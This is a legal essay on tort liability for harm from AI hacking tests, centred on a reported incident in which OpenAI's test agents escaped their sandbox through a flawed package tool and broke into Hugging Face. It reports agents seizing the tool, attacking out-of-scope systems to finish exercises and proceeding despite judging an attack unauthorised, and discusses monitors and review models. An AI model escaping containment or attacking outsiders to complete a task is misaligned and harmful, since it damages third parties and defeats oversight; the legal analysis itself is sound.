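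Judges can still find no duty on policy grounds, even when the harm was foreseeable. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California held that employers owed no duty to workers' families who caught COVID-19 from them, partly because of the burden such claims would place on the community. A developer could argue that lawsuits over safety tests would also leave the public worse off. Ramakrishnan himself suggests that courts might hold some participants liable only for gross negligence, and might exempt non-profit safety testers altogether, but his suggestion does not cover developers.

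### The Hand formula

To decide whether a reasonable tester would have taken a precaution, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the formula, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

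Suppose a developer is about to run a hacking test with a 2% chance of an intrusion that would cost outsiders $50 million, which is an expected harm of $1 million. For $200,000, specialists could audit the containment by trying to break out of it, and fixing what they found would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $100,000. The audit would prevent $900,000 in expected harm for $200,000, so a developer that skips it is in breach.

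The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. With the same probabilities, the audit stops being worthwhile if an intrusion would cost less than about $11 million. A developer could therefore skip the audit without being careless if the worst likely result was a few days' work for somebody's security team. Here too, a victim would want the court to count the harm that might have happened, including harm to people who have not sued.

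Under negligence, victims bear the harm that remains after the developer has taken reasonable care. With the same figures, a second audit that cost another $200,000 and cut the chance of an intrusion from 0.2% to 0.1% would reduce expected harm by only $50,000, so the developer need not buy it. One test in 500 would still end in an intrusion, and the victims would get nothing, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay them.

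Juries rarely do this calculation. The standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will escape. The formula is useful mainly because each side has to name a precaution and say how burdensome it would have been.

Ramakrishnan uses an invented example to argue that negligence works better than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt the developer. In it, the developer has assets of $5 billion, and the possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

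| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer, which cannot lose more than $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

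Under the Hand formula, the developer should adopt the comprehensive regime, because each step up prevents far more expected harm than it costs. Under strict liability, the basic regime is cheapest for the developer, at $60 million ($10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million). Negligence can induce more care, because if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and avoid liability.

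But this works only if the court is lenient. If it insists on the comprehensive regime, as the formula requires, compliance costs $200 million, and the developer does better by keeping the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence gives the developer a reason to take more care than it would under strict liability, but still much less than it should. He accepts that no tort rule is adequate for harm on this scale and wants regulation as well.

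### Running the test without the production safeguards

OpenAI switched off safeguards for ExploitGym, including the filters that stop its public products from pursuing dangerous hacking tasks. It has since found that those filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But the test could not have measured how well the models hack while filters were blocking them. Few juries would think it careless to switch off the filters for that reason alone.

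A victim would do better to focus on precautions that limit where an agent goes without limiting its skill. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has standing instructions to stay within bounds and a review mode in which another model checks risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI compared the Codex set-up with the simpler instructions it uses to test research models. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its usual level. The review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. If the agents could still show their full ability under those conditions, the precaution would have been a small burden, but if their scores also fell, OpenAI could argue that it would have spoiled the measurement.

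OpenAI's limited monitoring of research tests is harder to justify. A program that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff need not interfere with the exercises. OpenAI already had such monitors but used them mainly to watch its staff's use of coding agents. It says that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The extended monitoring uses significantly more computing power, but OpenAI could have adopted it before the breach.

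American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise put off making them. A victim therefore could not simply point to the improvements that OpenAI made afterwards. A judge may allow evidence of a repair if the company denies that the precaution was feasible.

Switching off one safeguard also makes the others more important. OpenAI accepts that research without the production safeguards needs strong isolation to be safe. Whether OpenAI ran this test carefully therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, which it had good reason to doubt by 7 July.

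### Resuming the test on 7 July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the 27 June alert, but the decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise because the company knew more by then. On 5 July, its responders had found signs of a takeover, including an unauthorised user account on the package tool and add-ons that let agents run commands there.

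According to OpenAI's timeline, a rebuilt version of the tool was online less than six hours after responders opened a security incident. The company withdrew the shared password the agents had used, blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. On 6 July it told JFrog about the flaw. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same tool.

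OpenAI would say that it fixed the flaws it found and that no company can fix a flaw nobody has discovered. This is a good answer to the complaint that it repaired the tool badly, but a weaker one to the complaint that it should not have given the agents the tool back, because they had used it to reach the internet in May and had taken control of it in June. A careful company might well have expected that the tool had a third flaw and that the agents could find it.

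The alternative was feasible. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it first cut off all outbound network access from the research environment and later removed the tool from it. Doing this on 5 July would have delayed some research. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay had cost $1 million. Waiting would still have been the reasonable choice if it removed a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million. The jury would have to judge whether the chance was that high from how the risk looked on 7 July, not from the fact that the agents got out within a day or so.

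According to OpenAI, the leaders who ran the July response did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May, or what the agents' communication meant. That would not help the company much in court, because a company is generally treated as knowing what its employees learn on the job, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless. OpenAI has accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

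The restart is probably the best ground for a negligence claim in the public record. A jury could find it careless without deciding any difficult question about AI. But the jury could also decide that two days of repairs and a report to the manufacturer were what a reasonable company would have done.

### Judging care in a young field

Jurors can usually judge a developer's care partly by what is customary in its industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. Few such standards existed in July 2026 for hacking tests on unreleased models, so a developer might argue that it did what everyone else did, but that is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug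 companies did not supply radios then, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Some scholars, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, would hold AI developers to a professional standard like the one for doctors. A doctor who follows accepted practice is usually safe from liability. AI testing has so little accepted practice that this approach would let a handful of companies write the standard courts would apply to them.

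A court would more likely piece together a standard from expert testimony, the company's own policies, other developers' conduct and ordinary computer security practice, which is much older than AI agents. Anthropic's halt to its cyber evaluations was more cautious than OpenAI's restart, but Anthropic acted after OpenAI's announcement, when every developer knew that a test could end in a real intrusion. The standard rises with each disclosure, so a tester who did in December what OpenAI did in July would have much less excuse.

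A court also would not need to understand how a neural network arrives at its decisions. Ramakrishnan compares this with claims against employers, where courts look at how a company trained and supervised its staff without examining how their brains worked.

A company's own statements can be evidence of what it could foresee. OpenAI lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks that its sandbox controls were meant to address, so it could hardly claim not to have considered that risk. In May 2026 METR published a report in which AI companies described models getting around constraints and taking reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. Van der Merwe and colleagues had argued two years earlier that such admissions help prove foreseeability, although they were writing about people who misuse released models.

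These warnings do not prove carelessness. Every leading developer has warned about dangerous models, and if a general warning were enough, any accident in a test would be somebody's fault. A developer that publishes a warning and takes matching precautions is in a good legal position. The warning becomes damaging when the company described a specific risk and did little about it, or when its staff had already seen the risk occur on a small scale, as at OpenAI.

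Weil's more basic complaint is that the standard lets off a developer who took every known precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that carrying on an activity at all can be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball that if a ground was too dangerous for cricket, the game "should not be played there at all".

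Judges sometimes refuse to hear arguments of this kind about ordinary activities such as driving. But a hacking test on a system with a route to the internet is not an ordinary activity, and a victim could reasonably argue that nobody should run one there. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because the other defence would lead a jury to ask why they went ahead.

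### Whether the carelessness caused the harm

A victim must prove that the carelessness itself caused the harm, not only that the test did. Giving many agents the same password to the package tool was probably poor security, and in June agents used that password to take control of the tool. But OpenAI withdrew it before the restart, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out another way. A victim who proved only that the shared password was careless would struggle to connect it to the July intrusion.

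Weil thinks many negligence claims against AI developers will fail because the victim must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips some safety testing and releases a model, which then gives advice that injures someone. The victim has to show that the testing would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on it. Nobody can trace the bad advice through the model's inner workings, so this may be impossible to prove.

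OpenAI's missing monitoring raises the same difficulty. The company's own finding suggests that an alert would have gone off in time, but somebody would still have had to stop the test, and on 27 June the staff who received an alert let it run. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that its staff would have ignored a second alert, but the burden of proof is on the victim.

The difficulty of proving causation therefore depends on how Hugging Face describes the carelessness. If it argues that OpenAI resumed without a thorough security review, it has to show that the review would have found the new flaw or delayed the test. If it argues that OpenAI should not have resumed while the agents could reach the tool, causation is straightforward.

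Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts already relax the rules on causation when strict proof would shut out people with good claims. He relies particularly on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital had mistakenly told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could show directly that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it.

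A California case that Ramakrishnan cites more briefly may suit AI tests even better. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that these failures had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A monitoring system would likewise have raised the alarm and left a record, so a developer that ran a test without one should not benefit from the missing evidence.

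Ramakrishnan admits that Calabresi's version of the rule is unusually generous to victims. Judges tend to relax the rules on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a victim with a weak case on breach should not expect much help. But people harmed by tests are better placed to prove their case than most of the victims Weil has in mind, because testers keep logs, no customer has altered the model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all able to reconstruct what their agents did.

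The remaining step is the scope of liability, which limits a careless defendant's responsibility to the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. The agents' own choices are unlikely to protect a tester. Under the Restatement (Second), a crime by someone else does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime made its conduct careless, and break-ins by agents are what make a hacking test risky. Hugging Face also would not need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the particular flaw, only that it could have foreseen that agents might get out and attack somebody.

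More distant losses would be harder to recover. If the agents had altered a public dataset and a company using it had lost a contract a year later, a judge might well call that loss too remote. The line is imprecise, and Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable concept that courts sometimes use to refuse liability that seems unfair.

### Letting a jury infer carelessness

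A victim may have a good claim and still be unable to prove breach. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not have supplied the missing evidence of breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the repairs before the restart.

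A lawsuit would let Hugging Face demand internal documents, but the company would also need an expert to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan thinks such experts may be hard to find. Many people at the independent evaluators used to work for the developers, some probably still own shares in them, and the evaluators depend on the developers for access to models.

Courts have an old doctrine for victims in this position, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the standard example, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passer-by. Barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so a jury may infer carelessness without knowing what went wrong. Similarly, in product liability cases, a jury can infer a defect from an obvious malfunction.

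Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI models. A victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of breach. The jury could find for either side. In a stronger version, the victim would win unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care. He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. It might be behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or behaviour contrary to what the developer specifically intended.

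The agents that attacked Hugging Face malfunctioned by any of these definitions. But Ramakrishnan's justification for the rule does not quite fit a test, because he is thinking mainly of released models. If a released chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the developer either failed to find that tendency or found it and released the model anyway, and both look careless. A developer testing an unreleased model is trying to discover such tendencies, so bad behaviour inside the sandbox may only mean that the test is working. The developer may have been careless, though, if the behaviour reached an outsider, as it did here.

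So the jury would have to infer negligence from the escape. That is easy for the tests that Irregular built, because a test environment that is supposed to have no internet access usually has it only if someone made a mistake. The jury would still have to decide whose mistake it was. The inference is harder against OpenAI, whose agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. If a capable agent can break out of a well-built sandbox, the escape is not strong evidence that the sandbox was badly built. The same point would help the victim argue for strict liability. A victim can claim both negligence and strict liability in one lawsuit, but evidence for one will often weaken the other.

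An older version of *res ipsa loquitur* requires that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan does not expect this version to be much use for AI models generally. It would be more useful when a developer runs its own test, because the developer controls the agent, the task and the sandbox.

He concedes that an inference of this kind gives victims less reason to investigate a company's conduct, since they can win without doing so, and that the public then learns less about what went wrong. But he thinks it would be wrong to burden a victim who has a good claim in order to inform the public. He also expects most victims to keep looking for evidence, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring a larger award.

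### Financial harm and a borrowed duty

A victim who can prove carelessness may still recover nothing for pure economic loss, because courts usually recognise no duty to avoid causing it. Ramakrishnan calls this a remedial black hole.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this point with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and starts saying intelligent-sounding things about the market, and somebody buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if he could have foreseen all of this. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who carelessly loses control of an agent that then defrauds people is in a very different moral position from the trader, but in the same position under existing negligence law.

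Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is close to what happened to Hugging Face. A model repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It deletes nothing and causes no tangible damage, but the company has to spend a lot of money identifying the threat and protecting itself. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ramakrishnan believes that current tort law would give the company no remedy. Hugging Face might do somewhat better because it had to rebuild machines.

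He proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. In the database example, a court would use the anti-hacking statute to define what the agent should not do, and then consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. The victim would still have to prove carelessness, but not that anybody at the developer intended a break-in.

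The proposal is narrower than a general duty to avoid financial loss, which Ramakrishnan rejects as far too broad. He also rejects a general duty not to enable fraud, because a programming teacher could then be sued whenever a former student cheated someone online.

Ramakrishnan describes the duty as one that covers releasing agents, so a court that read this literally would not apply it to tests. But his reasoning does not require that limit. Elsewhere he treats a developer that loses control of a model like one that releases it, and he includes escapes from test environments among the harms that negligence should cover.

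Some of his arguments for the duty apply to tests better than others. One is that AI developers have promised governments to guard against models that behave this way, and governments may have held back from regulating them as a result, so the developers should not now deny responsibility. He admits that this stretches the usual rule, because the victim may not have relied on the promise. Another is that tort law has more readily protected people against financial loss when they depend heavily on someone else's care. That fits a consumer deceived by a chatbot better than a company whose servers an agent attacks. He also notes that courts have created new torts before, such as those protecting privacy, when the law fell behind what most people thought was wrong.

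The argument that best fits a test is that the developer made the agent. Ramakrishnan supports it with *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected because the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud.

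The events of May and June gave OpenAI similar notice about its agents. The New York ruling would be a serious problem for an employer who learned that an employee had gone online without permission and taken over a company tool, then restored the employee's access two days after finding out. But the ruling binds only New York courts and concerned a human employee. To use it against an AI developer, a victim would have to persuade a judge, probably in California, to extend it to software.

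## Enterprise liability: the case for making the organisation answer for its agent

A negligence claim against OpenAI depends on what its staff did and knew. Hugging Face could avoid that question by arguing that OpenAI is liable for what its agents did, much as a delivery company must pay when its driver carelessly runs somebody over. The company must pay even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well.

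Lawyers often call this enterprise liability, but they also use the term for a broader theory about who should pay for accidents, and for a rule that makes a whole industry liable together.

### Three ideas with one name

Vicarious liability for employees is the only one of the three that courts apply every day. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The victim must prove that the employee did something wrong, but not that the employer did.

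The broader theory is that an activity should bear the losses typical of it. Guido Calabresi, later the judge who decided *Zuchowicz*, argued in 1961 that prices should reflect the accidents an activity causes, so that people buy less of what is dangerous. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends a similar rule on grounds of fairness. A large organisation knows that some accidents will happen however careful it is. Running that risk may be reasonable, but Keating thinks it is unreasonable to leave the losses with the victims when the organisation could spread the cost among the people who benefit.

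In one of his examples, a 1964 case, the Iowa City waterworks left its pipes in the ground until they broke because inspecting them would have cost more. The city had to pay for the resulting damage, since its customers had enjoyed the savings. Similarly, a developer that runs thousands of hacking tests may not find it worthwhile to recheck the containment before every run, but at that scale it can expect an occasional intrusion.

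The theory goes further than the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, because it can apply to activities that are neither unusual nor especially dangerous. Victims can't sue under the theory itself, but judges use it to decide how far to extend existing rules, especially vicarious liability. Critics fear that it would make organisations pay for everything. Keating answers that liability should stop where an organisation creates no risks beyond those of ordinary life.

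Industry-wide liability comes from *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours* (1972). Children had been hurt in separate accidents with blasting caps, and many of the families could not show which company had made the cap. The families sued six manufacturers and their trade association, which together made up almost the entire American industry. Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn, refused to throw out the claims. The companies had followed common safety standards and left some safety work to the association, so a jury might find that they had controlled the risk jointly. He thought this reasoning suited industries with few members. In 1980 California's highest court declined to extend it to the roughly 200 makers of a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it.

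The AI industry is small enough for *Hall*, but victims of a test will seldom need it, because the developer's logs usually show whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face would have needed something like *Hall* if OpenAI had never traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it would still have had to show that the developers jointly controlled the risk. Anthropic, Meta and Google shared a contractor, but nothing they have disclosed suggests that they agreed on how to contain their tests.

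### When an employee is acting for the employer

Vicarious liability covers only wrongs within the "scope of employment". Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an employee acts within that scope when doing work the employer assigned or engaging in conduct the employer controls. An independent course of conduct falls outside it if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer.

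A driver who speeds to finish his round is acting within the scope of his employment, even if the company has forbidden speeding. If he uses the van to rob a bank for his own benefit, he is outside it. Courts have traditionally called a minor departure from the job a detour, for which the employer is still liable, and a complete departure a frolic, for which it is not.

Lawyers call this a motive test because it depends largely on the employee's purpose. Geistfeld (2024) points out that victims of sexual assault at work almost always lose under this test, even where the job created the opportunity, because the attacker acted for personal reasons. Scholars and some courts have tried other tests, but he concludes that most have failed and that the motive test "rules the land".

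California, where a claim against the main developers would probably begin, is more flexible. Its courts ask whether the employee's conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the business. In 1975 an appeal court applied this test and held a construction company liable after two off-duty workers, who had been drinking on the site, beat up another contractor's employees. But in 1995 the state's supreme court refused to hold a hospital liable for a technician who had sexually assaulted a patient, so a victim could not count on the more generous rule.

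In the United Kingdom, courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected to the employee's job. The leading recent decision also concerned stolen data. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

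### The drunken sailor

The best-known American alternative to the motive test comes from *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), on which Keating builds much of his argument. Shortly after midnight on 14 March 1963, Seaman Lane returned drunk to the *Tamaroa*, a US Coast Guard ship under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. As he walked along the dock wall, he turned three large wheels about twenty times each, for no known reason. The wheels let water into the tanks on one side of the dock. The ship tilted, slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and parts of the dock sank. Nobody was hurt. The dock's owner, Bushey, sued the government as Lane's employer.

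Judge Henry Friendly, of the federal appeals court in New York, accepted that Lane had not been trying to serve the Coast Guard, so the government would have won under the motive test. The trial judge had found for Bushey anyway, mainly because he thought making employers pay would lead to a more efficient use of resources.

Friendly upheld the result but doubted the reasoning behind it. He did not expect the Coast Guard to screen its sailors any better if it had to pay, but if dock owners bore the loss, their insurers might press them to lock their valves, as most modern docks already did. He also thought it wrong to make the government pay merely because it could afford to.

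His own reason was fairness, since an enterprise cannot justly disown accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". The government had insisted that the crew be able to reach the ship, and sailors on leave often get drunk. It was foreseeable that one of them would do some damage on the way back to his bunk, and it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen that Lane would turn the wheels. Friendly would not have held the government liable if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking or caused a road accident on the way back, because its activities would not have created a risk different from those of the community in general.

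The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), a case about a children's home whose employee had abused the residents. Douglas Brodie, a legal scholar at the University of Edinburgh, describes enterprise risk as central to the cases that followed. A court considers whether the employer introduced the risk of the wrong by the way it ran its business.

### An agent that breaks in to finish its task

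If a court treated an AI agent as an employee, the motive test in section 7.07 would probably cover the break-in. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get help with their exercises. An agent that cheats to get the score it has been told to get resembles a salesman who lies to customers to meet his target, and courts often make the company pay for such lies. OpenAI could argue that the cheating did not serve its purposes, since it wanted an honest measurement, but the test depends on what the employee intends.

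*Bushey* covers it more easily. A developer that sets agents to break into computers, with safeguards off, should expect some to break into computers they weren't meant to. Friendly's doubts about prevention also don't apply here, because the developer can isolate one test environment much more cheaply than every company on the internet can prepare for its agents.

Under Keating's reading of *Bushey*, an organisation answers for risks that it raises above their usual level. A developer might reply that companies online face attacks every day, so an intrusion is an ordinary risk, like a road accident in Brooklyn. But the test added to that risk, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been online without it.

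The developer also would not gain much by pointing to the victim's weak security. Keating cites a 1974 Texas case in which a neighbour's vicious boar attacked a man. The man knew the boar was dangerous, owned two guns and was an expert shot, but had thought it would be unneighbourly to kill the animal. The court allowed him to recover damages because he should not have had to choose between staying indoors and risking an attack on his own land. A court that applied the same reasoning to computers would not expect companies to arrange their defences around other people's experiments.

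### An agent that wanders off

Suppose that during a hacking exercise an agent gets into a hospital's e-mail and deletes messages for no reason connected with the exercise. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example, in which a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. He thinks that treating the fraud as within the scope of the agent's employment would stretch the doctrine badly. The hospital would probably lose under the motive test and would then have to prove that the developer was negligent.

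The *Bushey* approach suits this case better. The scope rule exists largely because it would be unfair to hold employers liable for their employees' private quarrels and debts. Friendly noted that nobody had shown Lane's act to be due entirely to his personal life. An AI agent has no personal life. It runs because the tester started it, and its odd behaviour comes from its training or from the situation in which the tester placed it. Developers test models partly to find out what they do unasked, so straying from the task is a characteristic risk of the work. The hospital would have difficulty finding a court willing to follow *Bushey* instead of the rule that Geistfeld says prevails.

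### Lior's argument for treating AI systems like employees

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) makes the fullest case for applying vicarious liability to AI. An AI system acts on somebody's behalf and can do harm, but it owns nothing. When a human agent cannot pay, the law has long made the principal, the person the agent acts for, pay instead. Lior would do the same for AI. Borrowing an image from Balkin, she compares the principal to the rabbi of Jewish legend who made a clay servant, the golem, and had to answer for what it did.

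She thinks the principal is also the right target for incentives, because it can insure against the harm and can choose, train and monitor its agents. A negligence rule gives a company a reason to be careful each time it carries out an activity, but little reason to consider how often to do so. If the company must pay for every accident, it has to consider the accident costs of carrying out the activity each additional time.

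Lior identifies the principal as whoever controls and can monitor the system. In one of her examples, a security robot injured a toddler in a shopping centre. The centre would probably be the principal, because it sent the robot on patrol and could watch it, but the designer would share liability if it knew of the fault and had not updated the software. Lior admits that identifying the principal is a real problem for AI generally, but the problem mostly disappears when a developer tests its own model, because the developer is both designer and operator. It returns when an outside contractor runs the test.

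Lior's weakest claim is that an AI agent can never leave the scope of its employment. She reasons that it has a single purpose, is excessively loyal and lacks true autonomy. That was easier to believe in 2020 than it is now. One of OpenAI's agents considered an attack on Hugging Face arguably unauthorised, and the attack went ahead. Her conclusion can hold without the claim about loyalty, because an AI agent has no private life and so the principal cannot say it was acting on private business. Lior was still making the case for agency law in a 2025 podcast, *The Legal Maze of AI Liability*.

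It is also uncertain how much harm this kind of liability would prevent. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Lior's rule avoids part of the problem because the company, not the agent, responds to the incentive. But a company that cannot supervise its agents well can respond only by isolating them better or running fewer tests.

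*Developing a Contextual Pluralist Model of Vicarious Liability* (Brown, 2021) reports that several Commonwealth judges have questioned whether making employers pay prevents employees' deliberate crimes, given that the criminal law had already failed to deter the employee. A developer has more power over an agent than an employer has over such an employee, because it can retrain the agent or switch it off.

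### The objection that an agent cannot commit a wrong

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. A 2009 ruling from the District of Columbia, which Lior quotes, limits the employer's liability to that of the employee. If an AI agent cannot be liable for anything, there may be no liability to pass on to the organisation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has ruled, it treats AI systems as objects, not holders of rights and duties.

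Mukherjee and Chang (2026) conclude in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that *respondeat superior* does not apply to AI agents, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons. An organisation could therefore profit from an AI agent and escape liability for the harm the agent causes. They call this an enterprise responsibility gap.

Lior answers that the principal is not really vicariously liable. Since the agent cannot be responsible, the principal is primarily liable, and the victim need not first show that anyone else was at fault. She notes that the label can still affect the company's insurance, which may cover vicarious liability but not primary liability. Her answer also makes the rule less like ordinary vicarious liability and more like the rule on dangerous animals, whose owners are liable even though an animal cannot commit a tort. That is a respectable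 model, but a judge who adopted it would be creating a new strict liability for AI, which American courts have been wary of doing.

Another answer is to place legal duties directly on AI agents, as O'Keefe et al. (2025), who include Ramakrishnan, propose. They point out that current systems can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, and compare the change with the invention of the corporation as a legal person. If an agent breached such a duty, its principal could then answer for the breach. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, also finds today's agency law inadequate for AI agents but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

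Mukherjee and Chang would bypass the agent. In high-risk fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and a wider enterprise liability for organisations that deploy AI, reduced for those that can show good risk assessment, testing and monitoring. That reduction would bring back much of the argument about reasonable care, though the company would have to prove its own diligence. Their main reason is that human and AI contributions become too entangled to separate, which is less persuasive for a test, where no customer's instructions are mixed in.

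### The objection that nobody can define a careless machine

Ramakrishnan thinks an agent can have intentions without being conscious, so he does not share the worry about capacity where the act would be an intentional tort. His main objections concern negligence.

A court can judge whether a driver was careless because it knows roughly how a reasonable driver behaves, but it has no such standard for a machine. One proposal is to call a model negligent if it performs worse than a statistical baseline, such as the error rate of competent doctors. Ramakrishnan replies that once most doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's own errors become the baseline, so it can never perform worse than the baseline. An agent with many uses may have no suitable comparison. In a hacking test, the agent could be compared with human security testers, and one that attacks strangers falls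 well below their standard. Other agents are a worse benchmark, since an agent could pass because the rest were just as reckless.

He also thinks that looking for the model's carelessness can distract a court from the developer's. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because the developer gave it an unreliable database. The model may have relied on the database reasonably, but it would be absurd if that excused the developer. A similar problem could arise in the tests that Irregular built, where the prompts wrongly ruled out internet access. A human employee who believed such a prompt might have acted reasonably in attacking the target, so vicarious liability for negligence could fail because the tester had misinformed its agent. The warning signs that Anthropic's models ignored would help the victim's case, but the tester's mistake should count against the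 tester even without them.

Vicarious liability also misses parties who are not the agent's principal. A model no longer acts for its developer once the developer has published it for anyone to download. A testing firm that examines a model very badly, or a cloud company that ignores signs of harm, may not be its principal either. Negligence law can hold all of them liable. But Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one real advantage, because attributing the agent's "intentional torts" to the developer would compensate many victims whom negligence law leaves with nothing, including some with purely financial losses.

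### Would it be a tort if a human did it?

Still, a court needs a way to find that an agent has done wrong without deciding what goes on inside it. The most practical proposal is to ask whether a comparable human would have committed a tort by doing the same thing. If so, the court treats the agent's act as a tort for the purpose of holding someone else liable. Some recent statutes and bills use a similar comparison.

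Comparing the agent with a human also addresses a problem that Ayres and Balkin raise. If liability depends on intention and AI agents have none, companies could escape liability rules by using agents instead of people. Under the comparison, a court would consider only what a human who behaved as the agent did would have intended.

The Hugging Face case meets this test fairly easily, because a person who spent days breaking into a company's servers, copying its code and collecting its passwords would have committed torts in most places, and probably crimes. If OpenAI were liable for its agents as an employer is for its employees, it could not escape liability by showing that its repairs of 5 and 6 July were sensible. Under the narrower duty that Ramakrishnan proposes, OpenAI would not be liable if it had taken reasonable care.

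It is harder to decide what the imaginary human knows. If he believes what the prompt told Anthropic's models, he thinks he has permission to attack. That might defeat a negligence claim against him, but not necessarily a claim for interfering with somebody's property, because American courts generally do not accept a mistaken belief that the owner had agreed as an excuse for deliberate interference. The comparison therefore works best for break-ins and deleted records, which have a clear human equivalent, and works badly for ordinary carelessness, where the court must again decide what a reasonable machine would have done.

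### Sorting cases by who did the planning

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to make the scope question more precise by looking at how the human and the AI shared the planning. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of joint action in terms of plans that fit together and people who adjust to one another. Yao claims that AI agents' dealings with users look similar enough for courts to use the same features as a guide, but not that the agents truly cooperate in Bratman's sense.

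| How the planning was shared | Closest existing rule | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| The human controls every step and the AI is a mere tool | Ordinary product rules on defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent, unless the user approved the means |
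| The AI advises and the human acts on the advice | Professional malpractice and misleading advice | The human or the developer, depending on how clearly the AI showed its uncertainty |
| The agent drifts to a goal of its own | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

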